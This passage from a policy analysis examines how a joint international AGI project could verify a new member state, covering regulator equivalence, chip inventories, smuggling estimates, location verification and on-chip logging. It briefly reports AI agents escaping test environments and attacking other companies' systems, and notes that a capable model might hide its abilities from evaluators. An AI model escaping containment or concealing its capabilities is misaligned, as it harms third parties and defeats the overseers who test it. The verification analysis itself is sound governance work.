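The bottom row helps explain Iraq. A government that began with even odds could reasonably stay suspicious after a search that found nothing, even if the same search reassured a more trusting government. The documents of 1995 also hurt Iraq because they gave observers reason to raise their prior and showed that the earlier searches had been weaker than anyone had thought.

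Searching again helps only if the second search could find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden program would bring the 10% down to about 4%. But if both teams visit the same list of buildings and the program is somewhere else, the second visit adds almost nothing. Kelley would not have learned about the far south of Libya by visiting twenty more sites around Tripoli.

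A search that finds no copied weights is little evidence that none exist. If a search has a 1% chance of finding a hidden copy, a founding member that thought there was a 10% chance the state had kept one would lower its estimate only to 9.9% after the search found nothing. Its confidence would have to come from the state's motives and from control of the chips.

### How fast a closed program could restart

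A small remaining doubt is easier to accept if a hidden program would need years to become dangerous. Inspectors stopped special oversight of South Africa's old weapons facilities in 2004, partly because they thought it unlikely that anyone would rebuild such primitive bombs. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's ability to revive its nuclear program had "progressively decayed" after 1991, according to The Independent.

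Nobody has closed a frontier AI program, so the table below only extends the earlier chip calculations. The middle column is for a new training run of 10^27 FLOP. The last column assumes the state kept a copy of its best model and needs a tenth as much computation to improve it.

| What the state still has | New model | Improved old model |
|---|---|---|
| All 500,000 chips | 58 days | 6 days |
| 20,000 hidden chips | 4 years | 5 months |
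| 20,000 hidden chips, two years after closure | 200 days | 20 days |

The first row describes a laboratory that has only stopped work. If its staff are still in place, it could return to the frontier within two months, and an inspector who visits every quarter might arrive after the training run has ended. The second row shows how much delay removing the chips adds, and how much of that delay is lost if someone saved a copy of the weights. In either case, the state would also need time to reassemble a team if it had dispersed. That might take weeks if the researchers all moved to the same civilian institute, and much longer if they scattered abroad.

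The third row assumes that the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every 8.4 months, and that the state can learn the new methods from published research. If both assumptions hold, a closed AI program differs from Iraq's because its restart time gets shorter while it is inactive. Inspections that were frequent enough when the laboratory closed would then have to become more frequent each year, even if the state kept every promise.

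## Regulatory practice and the equivalence of an entrant's AI oversight

An entrant that closes its national program may still have private AI developers, and visiting inspectors cannot watch them every day. The entrant's own regulator has to do that, so founding members must decide how far to trust it. Governments already make similar decisions about other countries' aviation regulators, privacy laws and money-laundering controls.

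The project could require every member to enact the same rules. Assessors could then compare the texts line by line, with little room for favoritism. But a copied statute may go unenforced, and every parliament would have to amend its copy each time the project lowered a training threshold. The usual alternative is equivalence, a finding that another state's oversight gives comparable protection even though its rules differ. For example, one state might license large training runs in advance, while another lets them start after a notice period unless the regulator objects, and either system could stop a dangerous run. But equivalence gives assessors more discretion, and developers may move to the most lenient recognized state.

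An assessor would probably start with legal powers, and check whether the regulator can stop a training run or only fine the developer afterward. The scope of the law matters as much, because a strict law may exempt government laboratories or models that a developer uses only internally. The regulator's independence depends largely on who can dismiss its head. It also needs technical staff who can test a frontier model themselves, with more access than a paying customer gets. Developers should have a duty to report incidents, and face sanctions large enough to deter violations. Finally, the assessor would check whether the regulator has ever used its powers.

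### How the United States rates aviation regulators

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating other countries' aviation regulators in 1992, after trial visits to 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States (FAA, 2016). It puts countries that meet the safety standards of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. Because the FAA rates the regulator, even a careful airline faces restrictions if its country is in Category 2. Such an airline may keep its existing American flights, but it cannot add new ones or sell seats under an American partner's flight number.

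The FAA uses a risk analysis, rather than a fixed schedule, to decide which countries to reassess. According to its *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), it analyzes every rated country at least once a year and whenever new safety information arrives. The evidence includes ICAO audits, inspections of aircraft at airports, complaints, and problems that the foreign regulator has found but not fixed.

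The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) sets out the steps for downgrading a country to Category 2. Assessors brief the country's regulator, give it written findings and wait at least 15 days before a final discussion, which the FAA must initiate within 90 days of notifying the country. If the regulator has not fixed the problems by the end of that discussion, the FAA downgrades the country. The FAA can also act immediately when safety information justifies it.

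The FAA has had trouble deciding how to treat a country while its reassessment is pending. Its 2022 policy would have frozen the country's American flights at current levels as soon as the FAA notified it of the concern. The agency suspended that policy in 2024 and proposed a milder "Category 1*", with the asterisk publicly indicating only that a reassessment has begun. A joint AGI project would face the same choice between punishing honest states on suspicion and giving a state that is cheating more time.

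The first assessments found two-thirds of regulators deficient, and by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA treats this change as evidence that the program works. It probably is, but the two figures cover different groups of countries, because those without relevant flights eventually drop off the list.

The assessor is suspected of bias mainly because it restricts airlines that compete with those of its own country. After the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States for more than two years, but American airlines could still add flights to Mexico.

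### "Essentially equivalent" data protection

Under EU law, companies may send personal data freely to a country whose data protection the European Commission finds "adequate". The Commission examines the country's privacy law, its rules on access by intelligence agencies, its data-protection authority and its courts. The EU's data-protection authorities then give an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote. The Commission must review its decision at least every four years, and can suspend or repeal it after consulting the country.

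The best-known downgrades, however, came from a court. In 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbor, a scheme under which American companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the approval. The court held that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU, though a country may use different means if they work in practice. Under Safe Harbor, American agencies could override the principles for national security, and Europeans had no legal remedy.

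The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down too in 2020, because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson who handled complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, but judged the facts as they stood at adoption, before President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of an oversight board on which the Commission had relied.

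The Commission has an interest in maintaining trade with the United States, which may explain why it approved two arrangements that the EU's Court of Justice later struck down. One of them, Safe Harbor, lasted 15 years. Critics also accuse the Commission of a double standard, since EU data law only partly covers member states' own intelligence services. An AGI project would have similar reasons to be lenient toward an entrant with many chips, and the published drafts provide no court to overrule it. If the project made the same mistake, it could stop giving the entrant computing time, but it could not take back model weights it had already shared.

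### Separate grades for law and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, relies on peer review. Officials from several countries assess another country's documents and visit it. They grade its laws against 40 recommendations. The possible grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant (FinIntegrity).

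They also grade effectiveness separately, from high to low, on 11 outcomes such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. FATF (2013) emphasizes effectiveness and requires the country to demonstrate that its system works given the risks it faces. The two grades can differ widely. In a 2022 review of its own results, the FATF reported that about three-quarters of countries had satisfactory laws, but many struggled to act on them.

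After a review, a country receives a roadmap of improvements with deadlines. Countries with serious weaknesses may go on the "grey list" for increased monitoring, and the worst go on the black list. Before publication, other members of the FATF's global network check the report for quality and consistency, which helps protect against one lenient or hostile team. The reports on Canada and Türkiye went through this check after the June 2026 plenary (FATF, 2026).

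The Financial Action Task Force's lists are still open to political influence, because its member governments decide together which countries go on them. In 2021 India's foreign minister said his government's efforts had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. The task force's 2016 review of the United States gave the country the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the United States was never put on the grey list.

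The FATF's current round runs until 2032, and a country can expect a review about every six years, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *FATF releases rules for fifth mutual evaluation round*. A six-year interval is much too long for AI. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, it falls about 380-fold in six years, 52-fold in the four years between EU reviews, and 7-fold in two years, the point at which the FAA considers its own findings unreliable without regular contact. An entrant's law could therefore meet the project's standard at admission and miss most dangerous training runs by the next review. Yearly reviews, plus an extra one whenever the threshold changes, seem like the minimum.

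### Existing AI laws

Several AI laws now cover the developers that would enter a joint AGI project, though none was written to set conditions for entry. The table gives their main terms.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Sanctions | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market, with stricter duties from about 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
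| California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers above 10^26 FLOP | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
| South Korea | Systems above 10^26 FLOP, with separate rules for high-impact uses | Risk assessment and monitoring | 30 million won, about $20,000 | January 2026, with fines waived for at least a year |
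| China | Generative AI services offered to the public | Security assessment and registration before launch for services that could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | August 2023 |

Illinois goes further than other US states by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California has since passed laws on validating AI auditors.

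On paper, the EU has the strongest case for equivalence. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The delay of other parts of the AI Act to December 2027 and August 2028 matters little here because it concerns high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices (The Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*).

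The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so assessors would have to ask whether developers monitor their systems well enough to notice them.

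The AI Act excludes military and national security uses, as well as models built solely for research. This is a serious gap for a joint project, because an entrant that copied the Act could leave its national laboratory exempt. California's law has weaker sanctions, but it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally.

South Korea's threshold resembles California's, but its maximum fine is about half the price of a single H100 GPU. A review might therefore accept South Korea's statute but find its sanctions too weak.

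China is difficult to place. Its regulator can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a security assessment, which no American federal agency can do. But the assessment is mostly about content. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Passing is little indication of whether a model could automate AI research. China would do well on legal powers but badly on independence, because the regulator answers to the Communist Party.

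### Safety frameworks and joint tests

The project could also ask whether the entrant's developers have adopted safety frameworks, documents in which a company specifies the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The project could easily count frameworks but would learn little from the count, since a company can write a vague one or loosen it when a competitor gets ahead.

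California's law makes developers' published frameworks more useful by requiring large developers to follow them and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A sensible entry condition would also give the regulator power to reject a weak framework and to stop a release that breaches the developer's framework.

The project would learn more about an institute's technical staff from joint testing with other national AI institutes than from a list of qualifications. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024. That year an international network of institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, testing academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The pilot was useful practice in comparing methods, but none of these tests would show whether an institute can recognize a model that is dangerous to release.

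### Could the White House Accord count?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement. (The administration has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The accord describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method.

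In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, applies that committee's legal test to the White House's four-point AI accord. The test requires an agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The negotiator objects to the accord's phrase "we believe each company should implement" because nobody can show that a company has broken it. This objection is a little harsh, since the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends with the companies "committed to doing this", but a company that changes its mind faces no consequences.

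The accord became more concrete on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards are in place. Their work could still give a joint project useful evidence, especially if the project could read their reports.

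Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can also indirectly shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. A court might eventually hold a careless developer to them, but a ruling would come too late for an AGI project, which would need to prevent the dangerous run.

Commitments by firms should therefore count as evidence of practice but not as a substitute for law. The entrant is a state, and it cannot breach commitments that only its companies made. Those commitments would not bind a new developer at all. The state could fix this by making them license conditions, sending its own staff to check compliance, and withdrawing the license after a breach.

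### Would a founding member pass?

If the United States founded the project, as in Forethought's draft, and underwent the same assessment, it would do well on technical staff and fairly well on access. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center's independence is more doubtful, since its previous director was reportedly pushed out after four days. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the government also keeps the rules of its voluntary model reviews private, so an outside assessor could not determine whether they are equivalent to any others.

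The United States would fail on legal powers. No federal statute lets an agency stop a frontier training run, and the binding duties come from states whose laws the federal government has tried to weaken. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February the White House called a Utah bill on frontier developers "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

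This could change in 2027. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws survive. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). For now, a founder that asked entrants to have enforceable national oversight would be asking for something it lacks itself. It could legislate first, or accept a deadline for doing so, with the same consequences for missing it that an entrant would face.

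### Risks that nobody measures well

Aviation regulators learned from decades of crashes, and money-laundering assessors can count convictions. AI regulators have neither a comparable record of catastrophes nor a mature science of evaluation to make up for it. Even an independent, well-staffed and conscientious regulator might therefore follow every procedure and still approve a dangerous model.

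Relying on another regulator's oversight can fail even in a mature field. Regulators around the world largely relied on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes of the aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and several of those regulators then grounded it before the FAA did. The FAA would have easily met the usual criteria for recognition as an equivalent regulator.

A project could test an AI regulator's judgement directly by secretly training a dangerous capability into four of ten models and asking the regulator to find the four. A regulator that guessed would have a 1 in 210 chance of picking the right ones. A good score would be much better evidence of its judgement than an organization chart. But the test can only cover capabilities that somebody has already thought of, and a more capable model might hide what it can do. No precedent in aviation, privacy or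 banking shows that a regulator can judge such a model.

### Assessing the imagined entrant

Suppose the entrant has copied most of the EU's rules, and its national laboratory has switched to permitted civilian work instead of closing. The assessors use the FATF's two sets of grades. All the findings below are invented.

| Question | What assessors find | Law | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The regulator can stop a run, and delayed one last year | Compliant | Substantial |
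| Scope | The law exempts the national laboratory | Non-compliant | Low |
| Independence | A minister can dismiss the regulator's head without giving a reason | Partially compliant | Moderate |
| Technical staff | Six people can test frontier models; they found three of four planted capabilities | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Access to models | Full access at private companies | Compliant | Substantial |
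| Incident reporting | The regulator learned of one of four incidents from the press | Compliant | Moderate |
| Sanctions | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, none so far | Compliant | Unproven |

Actual use does not need its own row because it determines the practice grades. An average would make this entrant's oversight look respectable even though the laboratory where the state trained its most advanced models is exempt. The laboratory's staff could train another such model, so good supervision of private companies does not make up for the exemption.

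The project should not find the entrant's oversight equivalent until the law covers the laboratory and the regulator has completed at least one inspection there. It could meanwhile recognize the entrant's oversight of private developers, provided the agency's head gets a fixed term. The next review would come after a year and would repeat the planted-capability test on new models. If the regulator did badly, the entrant would keep its existing privileges for 90 days while it fixed the problem, unless the assessors found that a dangerous run was under way.

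## Counting chips and looking for hidden data centers

Even a good regulator can supervise only the computers it knows about. The project therefore needs an inventory of the entrant's chips, and a rough estimate of how many chips could be missing from it and what those missing chips could train.

### Building the inventory

A chip can be in only one place, unlike a copied model, so inspectors can account for chips roughly as they account for uranium:

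chips made + chips imported = chips at declared sites + chips exported + chips scrapped + chips missing

Suppose suppliers' records show that the imagined entrant received 530,000 H100-equivalents and made none itself. It has resold 18,000 abroad and scrapped 12,000, so it should have 500,000 left. Inspectors visit the declared sites, match serial numbers against the register, and count 492,500. The other 7,500, or 1.5%, are missing.

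Every term in this equation can be wrong. Factories discard chips that fail testing, so an auditor who sees only the finished ones has to trust the factory's reported failure rate. If a factory reports 70,000 good chips out of 100,000 when it made 73,000, it has hidden about 4% of its output. Chips that fail in use cause a similar problem. If 3% of the entrant's chips fail each year, it will report 15,000 dead chips a year, twice the number missing in the example. Inspectors would want to see the dead chips before subtracting them from the total.

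Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, especially if many small sites can train a model together. For new chips, tracking can start at the factory, where an auditor could record each chip's serial number and buyer before it ships. The buyer could register the chip's arrival and any later resale.

Chips that have already left the factory are harder to find. Astral Codex Ten argues that they are only slightly harder to find, because most of them sit in enormous data centers and investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Most of the world's AI chips probably are in enormous data centers. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that five American cloud companies own over 70% of all AI computing power, and that Google alone has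 about a quarter. But those companies are all in the United States, a likely founding member, and an entrant's chips could be spread over many more owners. Customer records are also much less reliable than Astral Codex Ten assumes.

### How chips disappear from sales records

The best evidence comes from smuggling. The United States bans the sale of many advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, and is more than the imagined entrant owns.

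Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this count because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up to include undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is discovered. This gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, and got 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates.

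The assumption that a quarter is detected matters a lot, and it is weak. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Epoch AI also acknowledges that combining the two estimates made the final range narrower than either of them. The export-side estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the other from 230,000 to 2.3 million. These wider ranges seem to reflect the uncertainty better.

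Other estimates are similar. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would provide, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

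Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Import records alone would not have revealed this gap. The gap doesn't prove that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

In another case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro helped divert $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company that had nowhere to store or use most of them. An inspector could have caught this by asking whether the buyer had enough electricity for what it bought. BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, now publishes guidance to help companies recognize diversion schemes. IFP, another Washington think tank, recommends that the bureau continue to track where American chips are sold.

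A third case involved a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the chips as diverted. The register therefore needs repeated checks, or some way for the chips to report their location.

These cases could overstate or understate how easy it would be to divert chips under an agreement. Most smugglers are private dealers evading a foreign government's rules, and reselling the chips is legal inside China. An honest entrant could make diversion harder by making unregistered resale a crime and helping inspectors find the sellers, but a dishonest one could organize the diversion itself, with better cover than any dealer has.

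### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in four steps:

1. Before the chip is delivered, it gets a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The register lists a matching public key next to the serial number.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
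4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check that the right chip signed.

The delay then gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in ordinary optical fiber. If a round trip between the server and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, and if it takes 2 milliseconds, at most 200 kilometers. A careful inspector would use the speed of light in air, which is about 50% faster, in case the operator has a faster link than ordinary fiber. Timing the chip's answers to several servers gives a circle on the map around each server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

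Network equipment and winding cables delay the signal, so the chip is usually closer than the limit. An operator can also delay an answer but cannot speed it up. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. The project would have to decide how many slow or missing answers justify a visit.

The weak point is the private key. Someone who extracted it could leave a small computer responding at the declared site while the chip was used elsewhere. The method therefore depends on tamper-resistant chips and occasional visits to confirm that the responding device is an AI chip.

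Even with better security, short moves would be hard to detect by timing. Moving a chip 30 kilometers changes the signal's round-trip time by only about 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Timing is therefore much better at showing that a chip has left the country than that it has moved to a secret building across town. That suits export control, which is concerned with border crossings, but an entrant that wanted a secret laboratory would probably build it on its own territory.

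The method is fairly close to practical use. *Compute Policy*, from the American research institute IAPS, describes an IAPS design that would work on existing chips, preserve privacy and be "reasonably tamper-proof". Computer scientists have estimated the positions of ordinary internet computers from such delays since the early 2000s, with typical errors of roughly 100 kilometers or less where the network is dense. But most of those computers had no reason to deceive anybody, so the results are better evidence of the timing's accuracy than of its security against a government.

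By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional, and the software was to be available first for Nvidia's newest chips. An honest entrant could use such software to support its declaration, but a state that wanted to hide chips would not install it on them.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would go further. As introduced, it would require location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law, and sellers would have to report chips they learned had been diverted. This would help a joint project track American chips abroad. Because the bill covers only exports, it would not help track chips inside an American founding member or chips that an entrant made for itself.

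Some governments also distrust the idea. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its chips, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking. Nvidia denied there were any. An entrant might reasonably accept timing checks only if it could examine the software and help run the servers.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Timing checks can't find a chip that doesn't respond, so inspectors also need to search for undeclared data centers. At about one kilowatt per chip, the 7,500 missing chips would draw around 7.5 megawatts, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes. That is slightly below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to become much harder, even without concealment.

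Power use is a useful clue because a data center runs day and night and turns almost all its electricity into heat. A grid operator would notice a 7.5-megawatt load but might not find it suspicious, because many factories and hospitals use similar amounts. Inspectors would need the utility's customer records, which the entrant controls.

Satellite images are best for very large sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses them to follow the construction and operation of data centers that public information doesn't fully cover. Images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not which chips are inside, or whether an old warehouse now contains any. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and public information as supplements, less robust than their six main verification methods.

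Public information leaves out most of the world's AI computing, even without a treaty to evade. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. An inspector relying on the same kinds of sources would start with a very incomplete list.

Purchases and permits can be revealing, though. Permit documents for 39 planned data centers in western China named the restricted Nvidia chips their developers wanted, about 115,000 in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The developers evidently saw no need to hide this from local officials. A central government running a secret program could keep such documents out of public view, but it would still have to buy cooling equipment, transformers and network switches from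 suppliers.

People may be the best source of evidence. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could expose any kind of violation, including a hidden site, without new technology. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as "unclear", because it depends on how many people are involved and whether they stay loyal or can lie convincingly. A state that collects intelligence may also be unwilling to reveal its sources and methods to its partners in a joint project.

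Published probabilities of detecting a covert project are mostly guesses. One reader of the AI Futures Project's Plan A announcement thought espionage would expose such a project more than 70% of the time, but was imagining a world whose governments had already dismantled the chip industry. This is one person's intuition about an extreme case, so it is weak evidence about whether an entrant with 7,500 missing chips would be caught.

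### What Plan A's 98.5% means

The most prominent of these estimates is Plan A's, which is that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) if it began a year before the deal. A reader quotes the relevant passage of the plan in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten reports that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at monitored sites. But the estimate in the quoted passage is a share of the world's computing power, not of China's chips.

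The reported 98.5% therefore seems to be the cautious end of that interval, rounded slightly. It is a share of the world's chips, so the chips left unfound could be a much larger share of one country's total. If Epoch AI's figures are right, China has roughly 2 million of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents, and 1.4% of the world's chips would be about 280,000, or 14% of China's. On those numbers, the United States could expect to find between 86% and 99% of China's chips, and 280,000 chips could complete a 10^27 run in about 100 days.

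The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, and it counts what China could divert "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might therefore strongly suspect a violation without being able to prove it. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

Plan A also estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of victory, according to a reader who quotes it in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. Inspectors could still miss such a project more than 10% of the time, because to win, it would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. For example, a 30% chance of staying hidden and a 30% chance of then moving fast enough would give it a 9% chance of winning. The reader also objects that China might benefit without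 winning, because the deal would slow the United States. An entrant could likewise have an aim short of winning, such as keeping a small program in case the founding members broke their promises.

Neither estimate applies directly to the imagined entrant. A state without chip factories would have fewer ways to divert chips than China, but foreign intelligence agencies would probably watch it less closely. The 1.5% in the following calculations is therefore an assumption.

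### What 7,500 missing chips could train

At the 40% utilization used earlier, 7,500 H100-equivalents perform about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP per day. The table shows how long runs of different sizes would take on these chips. The third column assumes that the state scatters them over many sites and loses half their efficiency. The last column assumes that the state keeps them together and adds 2,500 newly made, undeclared chips each year.

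| Training run | 7,500 chips together | Scattered, half as efficient | Together, plus 2,500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 39 days | 77 days | 38 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13 months | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10.6 years | 21 years | 5.5 years |

Whether an inventory that is 98.5% complete is good enough depends on the compute limit. The missing chips would need more than a decade to exceed Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP, but only days to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. To keep a forbidden run from finishing in under a year, inspectors could miss at most about 7,900 chips under a limit of 10^26, and only 79 under a limit of 10^24. Those 79 chips are about one in every 6,300, and no evidence on smuggling or hidden sites suggests that anyone could count so precisely.

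A state could match today's 10^27 model in less than a decade by waiting for better methods before it starts training. If computing needs keep halving every 8.4 months, it could wait about 28 months and then train for 12, finishing after about three years and five months. The total would be about two years at the fast end of the uncertainty range for that halving time, and nearly five at the slow end. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that a small cluster might need longer.

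Astral Codex Ten's claim that the hidden chips would need "north of a decade" to give China a decisive advantage depends on the same assumption. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reply defending the plan points out that algorithms spread to covert projects and computing power does not, which is why Plan A expands computing while holding back algorithmic progress. The reader who had raised the issue reasonably asked what would stop a secret team from rediscovering the forbidden methods. A joint AGI project would also make the hidden chips more useful each year if its own researchers kept finding and publishing more efficient methods.

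Chip wear helps the inspectors somewhat. The reader who guessed at the odds of espionage also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, the original 7,500 chips would never finish a ten-year run, and the state would have to keep obtaining spares, risking exposure each time. But it could still wait and then finish the run that takes 12 months.

Scattering the chips makes each site harder to find but creates more sites to find. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors would have a 30% chance of discovering one hidden site with all 7,500 chips. If the state instead used 15 sites of 500 chips, and inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each, their chance of finding at least one would be about 54%. At 2% per site, it would be about 26%, slightly lower than for the single large site. Scattering therefore helps a state only if small sites are very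 hard to find and the people running them do not know enough to expose the rest. Finding one small site would reveal only 500 chips, but it would give inspectors good reason to demand access to many other places.

Domestic production is a bigger problem than scattering, because it keeps adding to the number of missing chips. In the last column of the table, 2,500 extra chips a year halve the time needed for a 10^27 run. That would be 5% of the output of a fairly small industry making 50,000 H100-equivalents a year. According to IFP, a US rule that could permit exports of up to a million chips to China would supply about four times the computing power China could manufacture in 2026. This puts China's own output at the equivalent of very roughly 250,000 chips. If auditors missed 5% of that, 12,500 chips would go uncounted in a year, more than the imagined entrant's entire shortfall.

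No foreign seller has records of the chips a state makes itself. Such a state would have to let auditors into its factories to count wafers, rejects and finished chips, preferably before it joined, because every month of unmonitored production adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

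## Technical tests of what declared computers are doing

Even a perfect inventory of an entrant's chips would show only where they are, not what they are doing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Workload verification is the attempt to build tools that let inspectors check what a declared data center computed.

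### Logs on the chip

Much of the later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that AI chips log their own activity. Each chip's built-in software would periodically save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their logs, and ask the developer which transcript explains each snapshot. A snapshot that no transcript explains would suggest an undeclared run.

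Because the choice is random, inspectors can catch a large run by checking very few chips. A 10^26 FLOP run lasting 100 days would occupy about 29,000 of the entrant's 500,000 chips, or 5.8%. If every chip in the run had logged a snapshot, inspectors who checked 50 chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the run. For the same chance with a 10^24 FLOP run on 290 chips, they would have to check about 5,200.

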